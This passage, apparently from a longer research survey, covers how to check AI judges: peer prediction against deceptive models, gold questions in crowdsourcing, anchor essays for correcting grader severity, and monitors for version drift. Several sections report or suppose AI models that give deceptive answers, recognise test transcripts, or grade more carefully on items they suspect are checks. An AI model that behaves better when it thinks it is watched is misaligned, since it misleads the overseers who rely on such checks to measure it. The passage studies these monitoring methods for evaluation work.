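Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on signals from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, ordinary judging was worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive answers. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times the expert's size.

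However, peer prediction worked best with an expert of 500 million parameters and worse with larger ones. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
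| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The figures are all low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong. Qiu and colleagues found that average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best one, so even this method benefits from some trusted grades.

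The results also depend on most of the models being honest. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. A much smaller expert produced better results, but they were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. In the training experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers was instructed to deceive. The training also used a fixed set of scored answers, so the models could not converge on a shared shortcut over repeated rounds, which is the danger Gao and colleagues describe.

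In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini whether two responses came from the same source, such as two summaries of one article, instead of which response was better. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it recognises 90% and rejects 80%, the score is 0.7. Vague or invented summaries tend to lower the score because they have less in common with faithful ones.

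In all ten areas Robertson and Koyejo tested, this method clearly separated responses that preserved the source's information from those that distorted it or showed little effort. The same model did so in only four areas when it judged quality without seeing the source, and in nine when it had a reference. The new question was also more robust on one set of summaries when the researchers added meaningless patterns to the text. But they did not test responses that pack in details from the source, useful or not, to increase the overlap. They acknowledge that such responses could score well while being worse to read. The extra detail would then work much as essay length does in the classroom example.

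Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, applied peer prediction to AI judges. Several language models decide whether an answer is correct, and each earns a reward based on the determinant of a two-by-two table comparing its verdicts with another judge's. The determinant is the number of times both said "correct" multiplied by the number of times both said "incorrect", minus the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. If one judge always says "correct", the determinant is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is the best strategy under certain assumptions, and report accuracy more than 10% better than existing methods on several benchmarks.

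The determinant can still reward judges for agreeing on an easy signal, such as an answer's length. Suppose two careful judges are each right 80% of the time, independently, on 100 answers of which half are correct. Their table would typically contain 34 agreements of each kind and 16 disagreements of each kind, for a determinant of 34² − 16² = 900. Two judges that both went by length could agree on all 100 answers, 50 each way, for a determinant of 2,500. Chen and colleagues also keep the judges' behaviour close to its starting point, which Chen and colleagues suggest should be truthful. This makes it harder for judges to drift towards a shortcut, but it relies on them being trustworthy to begin with.

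A developer who knows what the shortcut is can use a more direct remedy. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studied online workers who might copy a language model's answers instead of giving their own opinion. The copied answers agree closely, so ordinary peer prediction rewards them. Zhang and colleagues collected answers from a language model themselves and compared workers only across questions to which the model had given the same answer.

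In the classroom example, this would mean comparing long essays only with long essays and short ones only with short ones. Students who graded by length would agree just as often on different essays as on the same one, so they would earn nothing. Students who read the essays would still earn 1.8 points, before subtracting the effort of reading.

After this correction, on two sets of real opinion labels, people's answers were still more closely related to one another than the model's repeated answers were, as long as the researchers sampled the same model that the workers might have copied. In that case, the method was the most consistent of those tested at detecting simulated workers who copied answers or replied at random. But the correction left some similarity among the model's answers, so a worker who mixed real opinions with copied ones more cleverly might escape detection. Zhang and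 colleagues conclude that detecting every kind of cheating may require many trusted answers. With AI judges, a developer can correct for answer length in this way, but not for a shared mistake that nobody has identified.

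## Whether raters can tell an anchor from ordinary work

An anchor's trusted grade shows how well a rater usually works only if the rater treats the anchor like any other item. Lu and colleagues decided against anchors partly because they expected students to discuss them in the course forums. Companies that pay online workers to label data have dealt with this problem for longer and on a larger scale. In crowd annotation, a company posts thousands of small tasks, such as drawing boxes around the faces in photos, and workers complete them for a few cents each. The company hides anchor items, usually called gold questions, among the tasks.

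### Making and reusing gold questions

*SemStyle* (2018), a study of computer-written image captions, used anchor items on the platform CrowdFlower. The researchers labelled a few questions they considered clear examples, and the platform mixed these "gold questions" into each task. Workers had to get at least 70% of them right. The researchers revised or removed gold questions that workers consistently got wrong, and made new ones from questions on which all three annotators had agreed. CrowdFlower never gave a worker the same gold question twice, so the number of gold questions limited how many tasks each worker could do.

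These are sensible ways to get reliable answers, but they all make the gold questions easier than the ordinary ones. Removing questions that most workers fail removes those with wrong answer keys, but also hard questions, where raters tend to make their largest errors. Unanimous answers are usually right. If three annotators each have an independent 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, only about 1.5% of their unanimous answers will be wrong. But if they share a misconception, their wrong answer becomes the gold answer.

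In *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) warn that if a company keeps reusing a small set of gold questions, workers can identify them by pooling what they know. Companies therefore need new gold questions, which are expensive to write by hand. The survey mentions a method for generating them by program, which increased the share of gold questions in the work without increasing costs. In *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013) proposed automating the creation of gold questions with adaptive exploration, which uses the answers collected so far to decide what to ask next, but they had tried it only in a simplified model.

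### How many gold questions to use

In reCAPTCHA, each user answered one question with a known answer and one without. A crowd worker may answer hundreds of questions, so a company has to decide how many should be gold, meaning it already knows the answer. It needs enough of these to estimate the worker's bias, but each one takes up an answer that could have gone to an unsolved question.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for numerical estimates, such as prices. In their simplest model, as in that of Piech and colleagues, each answer is the true value plus the worker's bias plus random error. The company estimates the bias from *k* gold questions and subtracts it from the worker's other answers. If *r* workers answer each ordinary question, the average squared error of the result is

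(*σ*² / *r*) × (1 + 1/*k*),

where *σ*² is the variance of the random error. The 1/*k* reflects the remaining uncertainty about each worker's bias. If each worker answers *ℓ* questions in total, *r* is proportional to *ℓ* − *k*, and the error is smallest when

*k* = √(*ℓ* + 1) − 1.

This is the source of the rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. The table shows the formula's results for a worker who answers 100 questions.

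| Gold questions | Ordinary questions | Equivalent number of answers if the bias were already known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 50 |
| 3 | 97 | 73 |
| 9 | 91 | 82 |
| 25 | 75 | 72 |
| 50 | 50 | 49 |

If workers also differ in reliability, the best number of gold questions rises from 9 to about 15. The number falls if the company also estimates bias from the ordinary answers, by comparing workers with one another, and a large project might then need only one gold question per worker. But this depends on having the right model. In a simulation where the model wrongly ignored bias, almost half of the questions had to be gold.

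At least a few gold questions are still necessary, in case all the workers share a bias. When 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items, Liu and colleagues found that every student tended to guess too low.

The square-root rule assumes that the worker's answers are scarce. An AI judge's answers cost little, but the experts who supply the trusted grades have limited time. For a judge that scores a million items, the rule gives 1,000 anchors, though far fewer may be enough to measure its accuracy.

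### Telling workers which questions were gold

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested a more open approach. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk drew boxes around the faces in 140 photos, which had 1 to 14 faces each. In the basic version, about a fifth of the photos were gold, at positions workers couldn't predict. After submitting a gold photo, workers saw the correct boxes, the faces they had missed and an accuracy score.

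The researchers measured how closely each worker's boxes overlapped the correct ones, with a missed face counting as zero.

| Design | Average overlap, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7 |
| Gold only at the start | 75.5 |
| Gold at regular intervals | 75.5 |
| Frequent gold at first, then less | 75.7 |
| The same, with bonuses, blocking and a running score | 79.3 |

In the first three gold designs, the researchers warned workers that they could lose future tasks for poor work, but didn't block anyone. In the last design, a worker who failed a gold photo immediately got another, and the program blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low enough average.

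The three simpler designs had almost the same average quality. However, quality declined as workers completed more photos when there was no gold or when all the gold came at the start, and held steady when gold continued throughout the work. This supports the argument that an entrance test can't replace later checks.

Some of the improvement may have come from losing weaker workers. Many workers left the visible-gold tasks after a few photos, and the best design also blocked some workers. The group without gold had only 24 people, so a few unusually good or bad workers could have affected the comparison.

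Workers learned that a photo was gold only after submitting their answer, so the study doesn't show that secrecy is unnecessary. It also had no group whose gold stayed hidden, so it doesn't show whether revealing gold afterwards works better than never revealing it. Its results do suggest that a company with enough anchors can reveal them after use, which lets workers learn from their mistakes and report wrong answer keys.

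An AI judge doesn't learn from feedback unless the developer adds it to the judge's instructions or uses it in training. If the developer does neither, revealing an anchor to the judge has no benefit and may make the anchor useless.

### Choosing golden questions for language-model data

AI developers also pay people to compare pairs of answers from language models, then use their preferences in training. Many of these comparisons have no clearly correct answer, which makes it hard to tell a careless annotator from one with unusual tastes. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend checking annotators with questions that have a near-certain answer and look like ordinary ones.

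An anchor needs an answer that attentive people agree on. Suppose 95% of them prefer the first answer. An annotator who reads every question carefully will choose it 95% of the time, while one who reads half the questions and guesses on the rest will choose it 72.5% of the time. If attentive people are evenly split, both annotators will choose it 50% of the time, so the question can't be used to distinguish them.

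To find suitable questions, the researchers used a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and selected the pairs where it was most confident. They tested this on six datasets, and in most of them the predictions for the most confident tenth of pairs matched the human labels more than 90% of the time. They suggest that human experts then check the selection. These checks would be especially important if the questions were for AI judges, because pairs that are easy for a reward model may also be easy for other AI models, and a preference the models share, such as one for longer answers, could end up in the answer key.

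In an experiment with 90 annotators on the platform Prolific, the researchers compared these golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. For each type, they separated annotators who passed every check from those who failed at least one, and compared the two groups' accuracy on ordinary questions. The gap was larger with the golden questions, so the golden questions were better at identifying good annotators.

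The difference may be partly because golden questions are harder to recognise than attention checks, but the experiment can't isolate that effect because the two also test different skills. A golden question requires the annotator to compare two answers, as ordinary questions do, while an attention check requires only reading an instruction.

Liu and colleagues also studied an annotator who earns a bonus for passing the check and adjusts their effort accordingly. If the annotator worked much harder than needed to pass, adding golden questions would quickly make the result almost certain. But an annotator who trusts the check to be accurate can work just hard enough to pass, which keeps the result uncertain. With *n* golden questions, the variance of the result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), so going from 100 questions to 400 would reduce it by a little more than half.

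### How well AI models recognise tests

Researchers have measured whether AI models can tell tests from real use by showing them transcripts of both. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used 746 newer transcripts and found values between 0.76 and 0.89 for 12 models. The two years' figures aren't directly comparable because the transcripts and questions differed. Within the 2026 study, though, the newest model from each of three companies did best:

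| Company | AUROC, from oldest model to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

Part of this ability seems to come from recognising writing style. When six models rated how closely conversations generated by one another resembled real use, all six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 highest. Which model generated a conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores, even though every conversation was real. An anchor written by one model could therefore stand out among work written by another.

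Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they regard their results as an upper bound on what models notice without prompting. They also assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

The "judges" in these experiments were models that only decided whether a transcript came from a test. No published study seems to have tested whether an AI judge can recognise anchors among the work it grades. Anchors could be harder to recognise than the tests in these experiments, because an anchor can have the same format, instructions and type of content as the items around it. But some anchors would be easy to recognise, such as the pairs of identical answers that Usami and colleagues used, which would rarely occur in ordinary grading.

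Even imperfect recognition of anchors can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge can recognise anchors with an AUROC of 0.89, and its suspicion scores for anchors and ordinary items follow bell curves of the same width. If it mistook 10% of ordinary items for anchors, it would recognise about two thirds of the real anchors. Some models grade differently when they think they are being watched, so suppose also that the judge correctly grades 90% of the items it takes for anchors and 60% of the rest. Its accuracy would then be 80% on anchors and 63% on ordinary work.

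### When copies share a leaked anchor

Repeating an anchor is less risky with an AI judge that has no memory of earlier items, because it can't recognize the repeat, while a student who sees the same essay twice probably will. A developer could give such a judge the same anchor thousands of times, which CrowdFlower's rule against repeats would forbid with a human worker.

The risk comes from anything that carries information between items, such as stored notes or further training. If an anchor and its trusted grade end up in a model's training data, every copy of that model may have learned the answer, which could make the anchor useless for all of them. Later models trained on the same data may have learned it too. In a class of 1,000 students, by contrast, a leak that reaches 50 of them leaves the anchor useful for the other 950.

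Adding more copies of the same model to a panel wouldn't reveal that an anchor had leaked. They would all do well on the anchor and agree with one another, as good judges would. A different model might not know the answer, but companies train on much of the same public text, so a published anchor could reach several companies' models.

### Fixed anchors and fresh ones

A developer can avoid most of these problems by using spot checks instead of a fixed set of anchors. Even if the judge is told that experts will check 1% of its work, it can't identify which 1%, because the developer selects the items only after the judge has graded them. The trusted grades also can't have leaked beforehand, because the experts grade the items only after the judge does.

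Evidence from another kind of test supports using live work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in actual use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. These models were answering users, not grading work, so the result may not carry over fully to judges. But a spot check is even closer to normal use, because the judge doesn't have to redo anything.

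Checking judges mainly requires expert time. Suppose an expert needs half an hour to grade an item. A fixed set of 100 anchors would take 50 hours to prepare, and the developer could use it repeatedly and on several judges. Checking 100 fresh items every month would take 600 hours a year, or 3,000 hours if five judges graded different work and each needed its own sample.

Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare faults. If 2% of the work contains a serious flaw, experts would have to grade about 2,500 random items to see how a judge handles 50 real flaws, which would take 1,250 hours. Planting 50 flaws would take 100 hours, even at two hours each. Fixed anchors with planted faults therefore take much less time to show whether a judge examines the work, but fresh samples are better for measuring its accuracy on the work it normally does.

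Using both fixed anchors and fresh items can also show whether the judge recognises the anchors. If it does much better on the anchors than on fresh items of similar difficulty, recognition is one possible reason. The comparison needs a fair number of items. With 100 of each, a gap between 90% accuracy on the anchors and 80% on the fresh items would be only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Detecting a gap half as large would require about 400 of each, and the experts would need 200 hours to grade the fresh items.

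## Twelve AI essay graders checked with anchor essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) directly tested whether anchors work on AI judges. In this audit, 12 judges scored 2,377 student essays that people had already scored. Sunkavalli measured how many of the human scores a developer would need in order to correct a judge or notice that it had changed.

The 977 Portuguese essays were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each has one human score out of 1,000, the sum of marks for five competencies, each marked from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual graders. The 1,400 English essays come from the 2012 ASAP competition. Two trained graders independently scored each one, so Sunkavalli could compare the AI judges' errors with the disagreement between the two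 graders.

The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and Qwen3-32B. They scored every essay at least three times, except that Claude Sonnet 4 scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider closed access partway through. The study cost about $460.

Sunkavalli pre-registered the main analyses, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. But Sunkavalli worked alone and kept the record of the plan's date, so no outsider can confirm that date. The plan didn't include the anchor tests, which came after the main results.

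### Many-facet Rasch measurement

If one grader's scores average 500 and another's average 600, the first may be harsher or may have received worse essays. Many-facet Rasch measurement, a standard method in educational testing, separates these explanations by estimating the quality of every essay and the severity of every rater together. It models the choice between two neighbouring marks, such as 120 and 160 for one competency:

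log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *α* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability of the higher mark and *P*ₖ₋₁ that of the lower one. The other terms are:

- *θ*, the quality of the essay
- *α*, the severity of the judge
- *δ*, the difficulty of the competency
- *ρ*, the effect of the repetition (first, second or third scoring)
- *τ*ₖ, the difficulty of the step from the lower mark to the higher one.

Severity is in logits, the units of log-odds. Sunkavalli set the human score's severity to zero. The most severe judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was at +2.34 and the most lenient, Llama 3.3, at −0.38. The difference of 2.72 multiplies the odds by e^2.72, about 15. If Llama is equally likely to give an essay 120 or 160, and Sonnet gives it one of those two marks, Sonnet's mark will be 160 only about 6% of the time. Working with odds keeps predictions within the scale. The Coursera model adds a bias in points,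 so it can predict more than full marks.

The model fitted these judges poorly because each judge's marks for the five competencies were more alike than the model allows. Sunkavalli therefore treated the model as a summary and checked it against plain averages, which ranked the judges in the same order. Plain averages work here because every judge scored every Portuguese essay, but the model is more useful in a course where students grade different submissions.

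### Severity that correlations miss

The table shows the results on the Portuguese essays. The errors are root-mean-square errors against the human score. The last column, calculated from Sunkavalli's figures, shows the error that would remain if a correction perfectly removed each judge's average severity.

| Judge | Severity (points) | Correlation with human score | Error | Error without severity |
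|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30 | .50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 23 | .50 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | .53 | 165 | 160 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55 | .49 | 166 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56 | .51 | 170 | 161 |
| Nova Pro | 63 | .51 | 167 | 155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 101 | .51 | 186 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 127 | .55 | 204 | 160 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 137 | .52 | 210 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 | .56 | 216 | 158 |
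| Nova Lite | 148 | .47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 189 | .53 | 243 | 153 |

The graders' severity spans 219 points, while their correlations all lie between .47 and .56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because taking 100 points off every essay leaves it unchanged. A developer comparing Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 by correlation would find them almost equal, yet students would score 219 points lower on average with Sonnet. Sonnet's error is the largest in the table before correction but the smallest after it.

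On the English essays, all 11 remaining judges were more severe than the trained graders on all four essay tasks. The gap between the most and least severe judge was 15–33% of the score range, while the two trained graders' averages differed by 0.7–1.0%. A group of eleven raters tends to have a wider range than a group of two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' were still 8 to 15 times as large.

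Severity also depended on the task. Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe judge in Portuguese but ranked in the middle in English, where Haiku 4.5 was the most severe. Rewording the Portuguese instructions left about 94% of pairs of judges in the same order of severity, compared with only 78% for the English instructions. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones for the same Portuguese essays made some judges more severe and others more lenient, by as much as 140 points. A correction estimated with one rubric may therefore be useless with another.

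Two of the audit's other results were less clear. Sunkavalli expected that removing severity would change which judges agreed best with people, but the rankings changed no more than they could have by chance. The audit also looked for a halo effect, in which a general impression of the essay influences all the separate marks. The pre-registered comparison suggested a slightly larger effect in judges than in trained graders, but the judges and graders had marked different essays with different rubrics. When judges and people marked the same traits of the same English essays, no judge showed a larger effect than the more affected of the two human graders. Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

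### Asking the same judge again

Averaging several scores from one judge reduces only the variation between repetitions, which made up 7.8% of the total variation in the Portuguese scores. It does not reduce differences in severity between judges, which made up 16.7%, or their disagreements about particular essays, which made up another 14.3%.

Most judges were already consistent after one call, and much of the remaining variation came from the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to a model's output. To measure accuracy, Sunkavalli averaged three scores from each judge and compared the errors with those between the two trained graders. The best judge did slightly better than the second human on one English task (an error of 2.63 points against 2.74) and worse on the other three, including one where its error was 3.54 points against 1.88.

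### Correcting a judge with five anchors

Suppose a developer has five anchor essays and a severe judge. The figures here are invented and much tidier than real ones.

| Human score | Judge's score | Judge's score + 160 | Straight-line correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 400 | 560 | 448 |
| 560 | 440 | 600 | 544 |
| 640 | 480 | 640 | 640 |
| 720 | 520 | 680 | 736 |
| 840 | 560 | 720 | 832 |

The judge scores the five essays 40, 120, 160, 200 and 280 points too low, an average of 160, so the simplest correction adds 160 to each of its scores. With a pass mark of 600, all five essays fail before the correction, although three deserve to pass. After the correction, those three pass, but so does the essay that deserves 560.

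The single offset fails at both ends because the judge's severity rises with quality. It raises the error on the weakest essay from 40 points to 120 and still leaves the best essay 120 points too low. A straight line fitted to the same anchors does better:

corrected score = 640 + 2.4 × (judge's score − 480).

This spreads out scores that the judge had squeezed together, and brings all five within 16 points of the human score.

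In the audit, judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. The panel's scores were 88 points too low overall. Adding 88 to every score would leave the weakest essays 150 points too high and the strongest 128 too low.

Some of this pattern comes from errors in the human grades. If a human grader happens to underrate an average essay, it ends up in the weakest group, and even a perfect judge will seem lenient on it. Sunkavalli repeated the analysis on the English essays, grouping them by one grader's score and measuring the judges against the other's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four tasks, but they didn't on a third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. A developer would need anchors across the whole range of quality to find out which of these results applies.

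### How much anchors improved the scores

Sunkavalli drew anchors at random from the Portuguese essays, corrected each judge and measured its error on 400 others, repeating this 200 times.

| Correction | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Single offset, 10 anchors | 167 |
| Single offset, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Single offset, 100 anchors | 160 |
| Straight line, 100 anchors | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution, 100 anchors | 178 |

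Ten anchors give most of the improvement, as Liu, Steyvers and Ihler's formula for crowd workers suggests. With *k* anchors, uncertainty about the offset multiplies the squared error by 1 + 1/*k*. If the error with a perfectly known offset is 160, the formula predicts errors of 168, 163 and 161 for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, which match the audit's results almost exactly.

More anchors can't reduce the other 160 points. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180, so giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of 180. Seven of the 12 uncorrected judges did worse than that. The best possible straight-line correction leaves an error of

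180 × √(1 − *r*²),

where *r* is the judge's correlation with the human score. At the average correlation of about .52, this is 154, so the audit's straight-line correction had already reached the limit. Correlation says nothing about severity, but it does determine how much error remains once anchors have corrected it.

Errors in the human scores make the judges look worse. On the English essays, the best judge on each task correlated at .51 to .69 with one trained grader, while a second trained grader correlated with the first at .62 to .77. Some of the 154 points must therefore be error in the human score, but Sunkavalli couldn't tell how much because each Portuguese essay had only one human score.

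The correction made a large difference at a pass mark. Sunkavalli tested Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges, with a pass mark of 600. Before correction, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. An offset from 100 anchors cut wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes to 16%, so 26% of essays were still misclassified. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions unassisted. A comparison on one English task supports this. Essays that one trained grader passed but the median uncorrected judge failed made up 66% of all essays. When the other trained grader took the judge's place, the figure was 4%.

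### How many anchors a correction needs

Other studies also found that a small set of trusted grades can help, but they differ on how small it can be. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), corrections based on 20 to 320 human-labelled items consistently did better than raw judge scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors. It got better results by showing the judge the same human-rated items as examples, though items used as examples can no longer serve as anchors.

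More flexible corrections need more anchors. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a simple linear correction with a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution of scores. The linear correction did better with 100 anchors, but the network did better on every measure with 1,500.

A developer who only needs an average could skip the judge and use the human grades directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected judge beats human grades alone only in some conditions. By the audit's figures, the benefit depends heavily on how closely the judge's scores correlate with people's. With 100 human scores and no judge, the average score of a large group of essays has a standard error of 180/√100, or 18 points. Adding a judge that scores the whole group, with a straight-line correction, lowers this to about 15, the same improvement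 as adding only about 36 human scores. If the correlation were .9, the standard error would be about 8 points, the same as with more than 500 human scores.

### What changes with a new version

Severity changed in all five of the audit's version comparisons, each time by more than chance could explain.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
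| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good classes would see scores fall by 133 points. Correcting each version with 100 anchor essays would remove the false decline on average, leaving an error with a standard deviation of about 7 points. A shift between versions can also be an improvement. Nova 2 Lite's scores are much closer to the human scores than Nova Lite's were.

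The judges' agreement with people also changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only their severity would change. All the judges ran on Amazon's servers, so part of each shift could come from the way Amazon served the model.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided that problem by using fixed copies of three pairs of open models to score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did but strong ones 0.43 higher, so no single offset can convert one Gemma model's scores into the other's. A linear correction fitted to 24 anchors did worse than no correction, partly because the old model had given all the anchors nearly the same score.

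Mistral Small 3.2 had a more serious problem. It gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though it wrote a different, specific assessment of each one. Its average score was higher than its predecessor's, so someone who checked only averages would have concluded that it was more lenient and that subtracting a constant would correct its scores, but the identical scores would have stayed identical.

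Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking three things, in this order, with about 200 calls on anchors:

1. If most scores are the same, or the judge no longer separates good work from bad, don't use it.
2. If the new version ranks the items differently by more than ordinary random variation, rescore old work or keep the old version.
3. If only the general level has moved, correct it with the anchors.

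They set the thresholds for these checks after seeing some of their results, but applied them unchanged to two further pairs. On 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and the procedure recommended a correction. On a larger set of ordinary proposals, the gap was 0.73, so the estimate from the anchors was too low. The two versions placed 33% of these proposals on opposite sides of a cutoff, and the correction reduced this to 19%.

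### A monitor with 20 essays

A developer can detect a new version by having it score the same essays as the old one and testing whether the average difference in scores is zero. This test doesn't require human scores, but deciding which version is better does. In Sunkavalli's simulations, the test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time with 20 essays. It needed about 100 essays to detect the 19-point shift between the Opus models.

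The reason is that the difference between versions varies from essay to essay. The smallest standard deviation in the audit was 47 points, and even then the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10.5 points. A 19-point shift is less than two standard errors, so the test would detect it only about 40% of the time. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points, and the test would rarely miss a shift of that size.

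The monitor gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. That rate is acceptable for a single check, but a developer who ran the monitor weekly would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a common kind of repeated test gave false alarms in 75% of data streams with no change.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. Each time the judge rescores an anchor, the monitor bets that the gap between the judge's score and the human one has moved from its original average. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the monitor's money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check after every anchor while keeping the risk of a false alarm within that limit.

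The anchors also help identify whether the product or the judge caused a fall in an AI product's scores. The anchors are fixed, so a change in the product can't affect their scores. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, which also made the product seem worse, the monitor identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 on a second dataset of summaries.

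### Item response theory and misleading reliability

Rasch measurement belongs to a family of methods called item response theory, which infer a hidden quality from test answers or ratings. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied another member of the family to seven AI judges. In their model, the probability that a judge gives at least score *k* is

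1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*ₖ))),

where *θ* is the quality of the work, *β*ₖ is the quality at which a score of at least *k* becomes as likely as not, and *α* is how strongly the score responds to quality. (This *α* isn't severity, as it was in the Rasch equation.) For work one unit above the threshold, the probability is 88% if *α* is 2 but only 62% if *α* is 0.5. The Rasch model gives all judges the same responsiveness.

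Choi and colleagues gave each judge its original instructions and three slightly altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. No judge was acceptably consistent on every criterion. GPT-4o, for example, was consistent enough on three of the four criteria for summaries but varied too much on coherence. More detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step often helped.

They then compared the judges with people. On text, the quality that the judges perceived generally rose with the human score, which suggests that rescaling could correct much of the difference. On some image tasks it didn't, so the judges may have assessed something other than what people assessed, which rescaling can't correct.

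Choi and colleagues require a judge to have a "marginal reliability" of at least 0.7 before they compare it with people. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't measurement error, and they write that a model with a low value "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that such a ratio also depends on how much the work varies in quality. If every answer is equally good, all the differences between scores are noise, and even a good judge will have low reliability.

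To demonstrate the problem, Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu had built the answers from these claims, so the correct verdicts were known. The table compares three standard statistics with the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions on 180 answers. An answer needed at least five claims to pass.

| | Haiku's verdicts | Perfect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
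| KR-20 (whether the checklist items rank answers consistently) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Correct pass-or-fail decisions | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Haiku scores better than an error-free judge on two of the statistics. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative, showing that Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the claims they didn't contain but missed only 0.1% of those they did. The study used one judge and artificial answers, but the objection is mathematical and doesn't depend on either.

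It also applies to the audit's finding that most judges were consistent after a single call. Sunkavalli measured consistency as

variation between essays / (variation between essays + variation between repetitions).

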